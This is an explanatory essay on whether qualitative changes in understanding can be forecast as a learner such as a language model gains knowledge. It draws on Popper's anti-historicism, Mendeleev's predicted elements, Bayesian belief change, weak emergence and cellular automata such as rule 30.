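# Can qualitative changes in understanding be predicted as a system acquires far more knowledge?

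## What counts as a change in understanding, and what counts as predicting it

A child who practises sums makes fewer mistakes at them. At some point the child also begins to do something new, such as finding an unknown number from an equation. Computer programs that learn from data show both patterns. Long before computer scientists took up the question, philosophers asked whether anyone can foresee the arrival of new kinds of thinking in people. The question became practical with language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Developers have trained them on more and more text, and they discover what a model can do by testing it afterwards. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that a dangerous ability that arrives suddenly leaves little time to prepare.

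Whether such changes are predictable depends a good deal on what one means by "understanding" and by "predict".

### Holding facts and understanding them

A person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing else about rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Understanding* (2021), uses this example to show that items of knowledge can stand alone, but understanding requires connections. To understand why a cup of coffee spilled, one has to connect the spill with something else, such as a knee that knocked the table. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, whom the entry quotes, holds that to understand is "to grasp explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". A student who memorises facts from a textbook may therefore know a lot and understand very little, an example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*.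 Catherine Elgin, in *Education and the Advancement of Understanding* (1999), calls a list of facts that every fourth-grader should know "slightly silly", because a good education depends on how a pupil's ideas support one another and on what the pupil can do to take them further.

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives a good argument that learning more facts does not guarantee understanding, even when they include facts about how things are connected. If a car's gauges go dead and a mechanic blames a bad ignition switch, the driver can believe with excellent reason that the switch caused the failure and still have no idea how. Similarly, a student can accept every step of a proof on a teacher's word and fail to see why the theorem holds. As Grimm puts it, one can "pile up assents as high as you like without getting a grasping". On an account Grimm takes from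 the philosopher James Woodward, the missing part is the ability to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, which means working out how a change in one thing would alter another.

Not everyone accepts that understanding requires an ability of this sort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Christoph Kelp, who imagines a being that knows everything, including which propositions follow from which, but never draws an inference. Such a being, the objection goes, surely understands everything. Defenders of the ability view reply that the example simply assumes that knowing every proposition is enough for understanding. The dispute matters less for real learners, which know a limited number of facts and have to answer questions. We can test whether they gain the ability to connect facts as they learn the facts themselves.

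Understanding has to be tested by performance, because the feeling of understanding is a poor guide. Psychologists have found that people commonly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are often badly wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills lists abilities that can be checked, including following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, drawing the right conclusion from a reason, and doing the same in a similar case. Mechanics who understand engines, for example, can make sense of an engine they have never seen. A workable definition of understanding is therefore a grasp of how facts bear on one another, demonstrated by explaining, inferring and answering new questions.

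Philosophers still argue about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge (Grimm thinks so, Kvanvig does not) and about how much falsehood it can contain. Elgin points out that Copernicus advanced our understanding of the planets while wrongly holding that the Earth's orbit is a circle. The definition above does not require settling either question.

### Changes of degree and changes of kind

A system might memorise two lists covering 1,000 married people, one of who married whom and the other of where each person was born. It can say that Anna married Ben and that Ben was born in Lisbon, but it can only guess when asked "where was the spouse of Anna born?" It has every fact it needs but cannot take the answer from one list and look it up in the other. Once it can, it gains 1,000 correct answers without learning a new fact. Researchers call this multi-hop reasoning, which means answering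 a question by combining two or more separately learned facts.

Memorising another hundred couples, or cutting errors on birthplaces from 5 percent to 2, would be a change of degree. Starting to combine the lists is a change of kind, or qualitative change, because the system can now do a kind of reasoning or task that it could not do before.

A correct answer doesn't prove that this has happened, because the system may have read that Anna's husband came from Lisbon and stored the combined answer in a third list. A fair test therefore uses people for whom no text gave the combined answer. A further check, based on Woodward's what-if questions, is to change the record of Ben's birthplace to Porto and ask again where Anna's spouse was born. A system that combines the lists will answer Porto, while one with a third list will still answer Lisbon.

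Even a system that passes has a very limited kind of understanding. It can connect two facts about Ben, but it has no explanation of anything.

The line between degree and kind is also less clear than it looks in the example. Grimm concedes in a footnote that the driver with the dead gauges understands that a sound switch would have kept them working, so the gap between driver and mechanic may be one of depth. In the spouse questions, if the birthplaces are spread evenly over 50 towns, guessing gets 2 percent right. If the score then rises from 2 percent to 30 and later to 95, it is unclear when the new ability arrived. The practical answer is to name the task and the chance score beforehand, and to count the ability as present once the system clearly beats chance on cases it has never met. This also separates novelty from suddenness, since a new kind of reasoning can develop slowly and a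 familiar skill can improve quickly.

For some researchers, a score isn't enough to show a change in understanding. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) separate the tasks that a model masters merely by getting larger ("more is more") from those that require a qualitative change in the network's internal structure ("more is different"). They add that nobody yet has a theory that predicts which tasks are which. They look for evidence that the network has come to use a compact set of general ideas, since a large enough store of special cases could also produce good answers. They doubt that language models have been shown to use such ideas in the way people do. They contrast a gifted mathematician, who explains more and more with a few basic ideas, with a vast collection of calculators.

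Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, interpret the evidence more generously. They too distinguish understanding from a collection of facts, and they look for it inside the network at three levels. At the lowest level, the network forms one internal representation of a thing that appears under many descriptions, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. At the next level, it links such representations into facts. At the highest, it replaces memorised cases with a short procedure that generates the answers. They argue that researchers have found examples of all three, alongside cruder shortcuts in the same models. Both papers look for compact internal structure, and much of their disagreement is about how strong the evidence is. A forecaster therefore has two events to predict, a change inside the system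 and a change in what it can do, and they may not happen at the same time.

### Five questions a forecast may answer

"Can anyone predict it?" runs together several questions. For the system with the two lists, a forecast could address any of these:

1. **Whether** a change will come. The system will some day answer questions that no single stored fact can settle.
2. **When**, or at what scale. It will do so before it has read ten times as much text.
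3. **In which area.** The change will show up in questions about families before it shows up in questions about chemistry.
4. **How large** it will be. The score on spouse questions will go from 2 percent to above 90.
5. **What its content** will be. The system will look up the spouse and then look up that person's birthplace.

A forecaster can get some of these right and others wrong. CSET divides the question of when into an economic question, how large a model companies will train next year, and a scientific one, what a model of a given size will be able to do. Someone might know exactly how much training an ability takes and still miss the date by years because a company ran short of money. Content is easy to state in the example because every reader can already combine two facts, but it is much harder to state for a kind of reasoning that nobody has yet.

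People who disagree about predictability are often answering different questions on this list. The argument that nobody can describe a future discovery in advance concerns content, and it would still hold if someone correctly forecast that a discovery was coming within the decade. A curve that gives a model's average error at ten times the training may accurately predict when that error will fall and by how much, without showing what the model will be able to do. Krakauer and colleagues ask what "cannot be predicted" means in the literature on language models. They quote a definition from a well-known 2022 paper, in which it means only that extrapolating the scores of smaller models would have missed the new ability. An ability that meets this definition could still be predictable by other methods.

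Any forecast has to come before the result and be specific enough that it could turn out wrong. "The next model will surprise us" is so vague that it would hardly ever be wrong, and it doesn't help anyone prepare.

### How a language model is trained

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, because researchers can train the same design at many sizes, stop training at any point and examine the model's internal workings. A network starts with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A large model has billions of them or more. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, calculates how each parameter contributed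 to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this over the rest of the text. The network learns that apples grow on trees, to use CSET's example, because this fact helps it predict text, and no programmer has to enter it. This first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining.

The usual measure of progress is the pretraining loss, which is the average error in predicting held-out text, that is, text kept out of training. If the model gave probability p to the token that really came next, its error on that token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The error is zero if the model was certain and right (p = 1), and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. For N tokens, the loss is the mean:

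loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, about 0.77. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^0.77, or about 2.15. It is easier to picture because it means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and they carry the same information because each can be computed from the other.

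The loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide a qualitative change. In the example of Anna's spouse, suppose each town's name is a single token. A model that guesses among 50 towns gives the right one a probability of 0.02, an error of 3.91. A model that can combine the two facts might give it 0.9, an error of 0.11. But if only ten tokens in a million depend on this ability, the overall loss falls by less than 0.00004.

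Developers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers or actions, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or a working program. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the resulting "reasoning models" as a new class of system, which also use extra computation to search for an answer when someone asks a question. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. Loss has tended to fall smoothly as compute grows. Scores have changed much less smoothly on individual downstream tasks, which test things people care about for their own sake, such as arithmetic or coding. Much of the argument over prediction is about this difference.

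There are four main positions on how much anyone can know in advance. The first, originally an argument about human history, is that nobody can predict future knowledge, because stating it would mean already having it. Researchers who study complex systems have argued that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. Many language model researchers reply that learning follows regular laws and that apparent jumps in ability come from how people score the tests. Others accept that some jumps are real and look for causes, in the training data or inside the network, that they could measure before the new ability appears.

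## The view that future knowledge cannot be known before it arrives

The argument that nobody can predict future knowledge comes from Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science. Popper aimed it at what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. Marx's theory was his main example. If there were such laws, a social scientist could forecast a revolution the way an astronomer forecasts an eclipse. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper set out to show in five steps that this is impossible:

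1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a science, fails.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and farming methods of his day. Malthus was wrong because he could not know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

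One failed forecast proves little, and the view depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet was and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper found his argument convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof.

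Popper's argument rules out predicting social developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. He thought economists could still predict what will happen under stated conditions. He distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). A scientist can turn a conditional prediction into a prophecy by adding the fact that X holds, but over long periods this works only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, like the solar system, and human society is none of these.

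A training run for a language model is much more like the solar system in this respect. Developers choose the design and the text, exclude most outside influences, and can repeat the run. So Popper's case against prophecy has little force against a prediction such as "if a network of this design is trained on this text, it will learn to add". His claim that future knowledge cannot be predicted is harder to answer.

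### Can a predictor predict itself?

Popper made a fuller case in *The Open Universe*, published in 1982 but mostly written by 1962. He considers a forecaster who tries to predict a new theory without understanding it, by predicting only the shapes of the letters a physicist will write down next year. Popper answers that anyone who could predict the letters could write them down today, and the theory would then exist today.

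A forecaster might instead predict which theories other people will come to accept. Those people may hear the forecast and react to it, which Popper called the Oedipus effect. McDonough points out that Marx may have set off this effect, because capitalists could read his account of how capitalism would destroy itself and change their practices in time. If the forecaster keeps quiet to avoid this, the forecast depends on them staying quiet, which depends partly on what they learn in the meantime.

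The formal part of Popper's case is about a machine predicting its own future. One obstacle is that the answer comes too late. To work out what it will be doing in an hour, the machine has to describe its present state and then everything it will do during that hour, including the calculation itself. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, had rejected perfect prediction because no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information.

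Even a machine with unlimited speed and memory would face another obstacle. Takács illustrates it in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* with an imaginary man, Peter, whose brain is deterministic. Peter knows the laws of nature, L, and the complete state of his brain, S. From these he correctly deduces P, which states what he will decide tomorrow. But reading P changes the state of his brain to S′, which is S plus the knowledge of P, and L and S′ may lead to a different decision, P′. If he then calculates and reads P′, his brain changes again.

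Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his decision with certainty. The steps support a weaker conclusion, because learning P may or may not change what Peter does. A woman who predicts that she will turn down a bribe tomorrow doesn't usually waver because of her prediction. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon made this point precisely for election forecasts. Suppose a pollster announces that a share x of voters will back a candidate, and the announcement sways people so that the true share becomes 0.4 + 0.2x. Announcing 30 percent would produce 46 percent, making the forecast wrong, but a forecast of 50 percent would be correct. At least one correct forecast exists whenever voters' reaction varies continuously with the number announced.

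A device can be built so that any forecast it receives turns out false. Takács describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb. A predictor forecasts which bulb will light by pressing a button of that color, and the box then lights the other bulb. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that such a box is easy to build and obeys ordinary deterministic laws. Even a predictor with unlimited computing power would fail if it had to press a button first. But a bystander who saw which button it pressed could name the bulb every time, so the box rules out only correct forecasts that are fed into it.

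Philosophers disagree about what this proves. Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács accepts, traces the failure to Alan Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that in many cases the predictor can store the right answer but can't reveal it without making it false. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the puzzle shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict an action while acting to disprove the prediction. Syrakos's reading seems about right for a pupil or a network that never sees the forecasts about it.

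Ismael gives a more general reason to doubt that any predictor inside the world could be perfect. The laws of motion allow a later event to go either way, however many past events the predictor has recorded, because something unrecorded might also act on that event. To rule this out, the predictor would have to know that its records are complete, and adding more records can never establish that. This is a good argument against certainty but not against accurate prediction, since astronomers face the same limit and still predict eclipses very well.

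Most people who forecast learning are forecasting someone else's. A teacher can say in September that a pupil will understand fractions by spring, and can describe in detail what the pupil will then be able to do. Popper's argument doesn't apply to this forecast, because the teacher already has the knowledge the pupil will gain. The forecast does depend on lessons the teacher hasn't planned yet, and in *After Virtue* (1981) the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre uses this kind of dependence to argue that the limits on predicting ourselves also limit our predictions of other people. In practice, a rough plan for the year is enough for the teacher to make the forecast.

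The developers of a language model are in the teacher's position if the ability in question is one that people already have, such as using two separate lists to work out where Anna's spouse was born. They lose that advantage once the model goes beyond what they know. Scientists trying to forecast the next theory in their own field face the same difficulty, as does anyone trying to forecast minds greater than ours, a case the writer Vernor Vinge made famous.

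### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

MacIntyre also illustrates the argument with a story set in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub for the first time, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just invented it by describing it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires working out the concept.

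The forecaster gets into trouble by being so specific. Suppose the prediction had been that within ten years two people will be able to move a load that now takes twenty. Making that prediction doesn't require inventing anything, yet it could turn out false, and it would be useful to anyone planning to build with heavy stones. *Popper and the Course of History*, a Mises Wire article from an institute that promotes the Austrian School of economics, gives a real example: at the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (Macdonald, 1995) cites Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger, who defended prediction in the social sciences in 1975 with an emphasis on the type of knowledge to come.

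An article in Mises Wire raises a more basic objection. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. It follows that nobody knows any of it now, but not that any such knowledge is coming, or that nobody can predict what people will later accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who warns a class that they can't know the right answers to exam questions whose right answers they don't know, which is true even if the exam contains no such questions.

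Most people would still bet that later discoveries will surprise us, because past ones did. This is an ordinary inference from experience, but it is also a historical forecast that knowledge will keep growing and changing how people live. Popper's case against predicting history therefore depends on at least one historical prediction being sound.

This objection does not refute MacIntyre's story, because nobody can state an idea in full without having it, however future knowledge is defined. But a person can have an idea without knowing that it is true, and a famous episode in chemistry shows how much a forecaster can do with such an idea.

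### Mendeleev's missing elements

In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev, a Russian chemist, arranged the 63 known elements mainly by atomic weight so that elements with similar properties fell into the same group, and he left gaps where the pattern implied an undiscovered element. In 1871 he described three of the missing elements in detail. For the one below silicon, he predicted an atomic weight of about 72, a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre and a chloride that boils below 100°C. In 1886 Clemens Winkler discovered this element, germanium, which has an atomic weight of 72.6, a density of 5.3 and a chloride that boils at about 85°C.

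Chemists had already found the other two, gallium in 1875 and scandium in 1879. When gallium's discoverer reported a density of 4.7, Mendeleev objected that it should be about 5.9 and suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer sample did give 5.9.

In 1871 Mendeleev had only a conjecture about germanium, which other chemists could reasonably doubt until a sample of the element settled the matter. This is a reply to a defender of Popper, who could say that Mendeleev wasn't predicting future knowledge because he already had it. So a person can describe a discovery before it happens, and say how likely it is, if the concepts needed to describe it already exist. Mendeleev had the concepts of an element, an atomic weight and a chloride, and his table had an empty place for germanium.

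Mendeleev's periodic table had no place for argon, even though he had used it to describe germanium fifteen years before that element was discovered. In the early 1890s Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from the air was about half a percent denser than nitrogen made from chemical compounds. In 1894 he and William Ramsay traced the difference to an unknown gas that would not react with anything they tried. Mendeleev at first suspected that it was a form of nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule. Within a few years Ramsay and his colleagues had also found neon, krypton and xenon, and chemists had to add a new group to the table. Mendeleev also could not have predicted the modern explanation of the table's shape, which depends on electrons and atomic numbers.

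### Forecasting one's own beliefs

With germanium, chemists could state the possibilities but did not know which was true. According to probability theory, the opinion that people in this position hold now must equal the average of the opinions they might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one.

Imagine a chemist who gives a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that a certain mineral contains the element missing below silicon. A test gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if the element is present and 20 percent of the time if it is absent. Before running the test, the chemist can calculate:

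- probability of a positive result = 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38
- belief after a positive result = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63
- belief after a negative result = 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.10
- average later belief = 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30

The average always equals the starting probability, which is 0.30 in this example. For a hypothesis H and possible results e, the average later belief is the sum of P(e) × P(H given e). Each term is the probability that H and e are both true, and these terms add up to P(H) over all possible results. Intuitively, if the chemist expected the test to raise the probability on average, that expectation would be a reason to raise it before running the test.

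A consistent reasoner cannot foresee a net change in their own opinion, and to that extent Popper's slogan is strictly correct. But the chemist can still predict a good deal about how the test might change their belief. The belief has a 62% chance of falling by 0.20 and a 38% chance of rising by 0.33, so the two balance. The expected size of the shift, ignoring its direction, is 0.38 × 0.33 + 0.62 × 0.20, or about 0.25. The chemist can therefore say that this test will probably matter a great deal and that a less accurate one would hardly be worth doing.

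There is even a limit on how much all future evidence can be expected to move a belief. If the present probability is p, the expected sum of the squares of all later shifts cannot exceed p(1 − p). For the chemist, this limit is 0.21, and the single test accounts for 0.067, about a third of it.

The rule assumes that the reasoner will use the evidence properly and forget nothing. A driver who expects to feel fit to drive after four drinks, for example, shouldn't adopt that opinion in advance.

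### Possibilities that nobody has listed

The calculation also assumes that the chemist has a complete list of hypotheses and knows how likely each test result would be if each hypothesis were true. A chemist in 1890 could have added "something nobody has thought of" to the list and given it a probability of 0.05. But there is no way to say how dense nitrogen from the air should be if that hypothesis is true, so Rayleigh's measurement could not have raised or lowered the 0.05 by the usual rule.

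Economists and philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility awareness growth. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, known as reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when a new one is added. Suppose a doctor gives two diagnoses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then learns of a third disease and gives it 0.2. Under the rule, the first two should fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which preserves their ratio of three to two. The rule does not determine what probability the third disease should get. It also can't help with forecasting, because nobody can apply it until the new possibility is known.

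In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can change even the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one example, a person whose partner claims to be working late sees the partner go into a best friend's house. An affair seems much more likely than an innocent friendship. Then someone mentions that the two might be planning a surprise party, which the person had never considered. This makes an affair less likely compared with friendship, because friendship would now explain the visit perfectly well.

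This is very close to a change in understanding. The person has learned no new fact about that evening, but a new idea has changed how the old facts relate to one another. The rule about average later beliefs cannot cover this kind of change, since the person could not have included the party in the calculation. Steele and Stefánsson still think that people can learn to recognise when they are likely to be missing something. For example, a doctor in a country with unfamiliar diseases has more reason to expect a diagnosis not on the list than one who has worked in the same town for thirty years.

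In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people who have never had a child cannot know what being a parent will be like for them, although they can name the possibility and may even know the due date. Listing more possibilities would not give them this knowledge. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about, so their present preferences are a poor guide to how they will judge the experience afterwards.

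Critics reply that other parents' reports are decent evidence, and for many purposes they are. Surveys can predict how much sleep new parents will lose and how satisfied they will say they are. Paul argues that neither the reports nor the surveys convey the experience itself. A forecaster can correctly predict that a change will happen and what its measurable effects will be, and still not know what it is like to live through.

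### Which questions the argument closes off

A forecast may cover whether a change will come, when, in which area, how large it will be and what its content will be. These arguments rule out only predictions of content, and only where the content needs a concept or an experience that the forecaster lacks. Mendeleev, for example, could predict germanium using concepts he already had, but not the theory of electrons, which needed concepts he lacked.

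Predicting whether something new will turn up is often much easier than predicting what it will be. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance of something new from past observations. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 moths, and 30 of them are the only specimens of their species in the collection. The chance that the next moth belongs to a species not yet in the collection is then about 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent, although the naturalist can't say what it will look like. The estimate is good only if the next moth comes from the same woods as the others. That condition may not hold for a learner that takes in a hundred times more than before, just as it wouldn't hold for a naturalist who had moved to another continent.

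Past experience can also suggest roughly when discoveries will come and in which area. In the early 1860s chemists used a new instrument, the spectroscope, to find caesium, rubidium, thallium and indium within about four years. Any of them could have predicted in 1863 that the spectroscope would soon lead to the discovery of more elements, as it did with gallium.

A forecaster can predict the size of a change by choosing a test in advance and predicting the score, without knowing how the learner will achieve it. Mathematicians do something similar when they bet that someone will settle a conjecture within five years. They can make the bet without knowing any of the proof, and they can still lose it. Popper's logic cannot settle how often such forecasts are right, which has to be checked against the record.

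## The view that one can only run the system and watch

Popper's argument is about forecasters who lack the concepts they need. Other researchers have argued that even a forecaster who has all the concepts and knows exactly how a system works may have no way to learn what it will do except to run it and watch.

### New properties in large systems

The physicist Philip Anderson made an influential early case for this view in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same few basic laws, but denies that a scientist who knew them could "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". Large collections of particles have properties that nobody would guess from studying a few.

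Ammonia, for example, is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base to the other side, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule with phosphorus in place of nitrogen weighs twice as much and flips at a tenth of the rate, and nobody has seen the much heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, stays left-handed or right-handed permanently, although the laws that govern it are the same for both forms.

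A chemist might have foreseen this, because the flipping slows down as the molecules get heavier. Superconductivity was much harder to foresee. Physicists discovered in 1911 that some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold. According to Anderson, physicists had every law they needed to explain this 30 years before anyone explained it. If they couldn't derive an effect they could already see in the laboratory, they would hardly have predicted it beforehand.

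This is good evidence that the properties of large systems are hard to foresee, but not that foreseeing them is impossible. After physicists explained superconductivity in 1957, they could use the theory to predict effects that nobody had seen. In 1962 Brian Josephson predicted that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating layer without any voltage, and experiments soon confirmed this.

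### Weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau tried to define the cases in which watching is the only option. He calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it follows from a system's parts and rules but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rules one step at a time.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. The glider, a pattern of five cells, regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so after four million steps it will have moved a million cells. The R pentomino also has five cells, but nobody knows how to work out beforehand how it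 will spread and throw off debris. People learned whether it would grow for ever by running it, and it settled down after 1,103 steps.

According to Bedau, even a being with unlimited speed would have to simulate the system, so the need to simulate doesn't come from human limitations. But he knows of no proof that the R pentomino has no shortcut, and relies on nobody having found one. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a similar objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who thinks that weak emergence can only describe the state of our knowledge. There is a proof about the Game of Life as a whole. Conway showed how to build a working computer out of its patterns, so Turing's theorem applies, and no single method can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Particular patterns, such as the glider, can still have shortcuts.

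A property that we can only detect by simulating each case can still follow a statistical law across many cases. For most random grids, nobody can tell by looking whether a glider will appear within 100 steps. But we can run many random grids and use the proportion that produce a glider in that time as the probability for the next one.

Bedau gives a more impressive example from a simulation by Norman Packard, in which simple creatures search for food and evolve. Earlier runs had shown that populations do best with a mutation rate of very roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, high enough to produce new strategies and low enough to keep good ones. The researchers therefore expected that a mutation rate that could itself evolve would fall to about that level, and it did. They then scrambled every creature's food-finding genes, so that the population needed new strategies more than old ones. The mutation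 rate rose and later fell back, as they expected. They could not have worked this out from the rules alone, but they could predict new runs from what they had seen in earlier ones.

A simulation can also be a forecast if it finishes before the real event, as a weather model does. This helps less with a language model, because an exact simulation would be another training run that needs as much computation as the original.

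### Rule 30

The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a much broader claim in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He argues that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find its state after many steps with much less work than running them all.

Many of Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all follow the same small table. In rule 30, each cell is 1 or 0, and its next value depends on its own present value and those of its two neighbours:

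| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its name from the bottom row, which is the number 30 in binary. These are the first steps from a single 1, with dots for zeros:

```
step 0    . . . . 1 . . . .
step 1    . . . 1 1 1 . . .
step 2    . . 1 1 . . 1 . .
step 3    . 1 1 . 1 1 1 1 .
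step 4    1 1 . . 1 . . . 1
```

The centre cell at step 2 is 0, for example, because the three cells above it are all 1s. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and goes on looking random. The pattern gets two cells wider at each step, so finding the centre cell at step n by running the rule takes about n² updates, or a trillion for step one million.

Rule 128 gives an example of a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so a solid run of 1s loses one cell from each end at every step. We can therefore calculate, without simulating each step, that a run of 1,001 will have shrunk to a single cell after 500 steps.

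Nobody has proved that rule 30 has no shortcut. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for answers to three questions about the centre column. One is whether finding the nth cell takes work at least proportional to n, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) leaves it open. Another is whether the column ever starts to repeat. It doesn't in the first billion steps. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column never settles on a single value, but it could still fall into a longer cycle.

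Some automata have shortcuts that are far from obvious. In rule 22, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the three cells above it is 1. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for the pattern that grows from a single 1. After 2k steps, the number of cells equal to 1 is 2ᵐ, where m is the number of 1s in k written in binary. At step one million, k is 500,000, which has seven 1s in binary, so the row has 2⁷ = 128 cells equal to 1.

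Wolfram suspects that systems that look complex but have shortcuts are very rare. He may be right, but he is judging from experience, and any given system could be an exception.

### Predicting a summary of the system

If rule 30 has no shortcut, that matters mainly to someone who needs the exact value of a distant cell. The air in an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) points out that nobody can predict the path of any of them beyond a few collisions. Engineers can still predict the air pressure, because it depends only on averages.

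In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether cellular automata have predictable summaries of this kind, and their results are the best reply to Wolfram. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, used a method called coarse-graining:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a summary that turns each block into one coarse cell.
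3. Look for a rule for the coarse cells that always agrees with the original. Summarising the row and running the coarse rule for one step must give the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then summarising.

If no such rule exists, they try another block size or another summary.

They succeeded with rule 146, in which a cell becomes 1 if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111. It produces a disorderly pattern and may be irreducible. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and summarised 111 as 1 and every other block as 0. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, in which solid runs shrink. This works because in rule 146 three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier. A solid run of 9,000 cells therefore disappears after exactly 4,500 steps, whatever surrounds it.

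The summary keeps only the solid blocks. Once the last long run has gone, it correctly predicts that there will never be another solid block, but it leaves out the disorderly pattern of shorter runs, which may continue indefinitely.

Changing some of the detail that coarse-graining discards makes no difference after a few steps, but some of the discarded detail matters a lot. In rule 146, for example, changing one block in the starting state can alter the pattern over an ever wider area while the summary stays exactly the same. A forecaster can therefore predict the summary correctly without knowing how the detail will turn out.

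Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules of this type, but some of the summaries are trivial. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it is the only one of the 256 that they considered proven irreducible. One of its predictable summaries records only where the block 01010 occurs. Rule 110 can't produce that block, so the forecast is that it will never appear after the starting row. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example, in which a simple summary of another automaton that can carry out any computation correctly follows three kinds of lasting structure.

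They failed with 16 rules, including rule 30. They suspect that larger blocks would have worked, but the number of ways to summarise a block as 1 or 0 rises from about 65,000 for blocks of four cells to more than four billion for blocks of five. They also accepted only summaries that are always exactly right. A looser summary seems to work for rule 30, since about half of the centre cells computed so far are 1s, and it would be reasonable to bet that this will continue.

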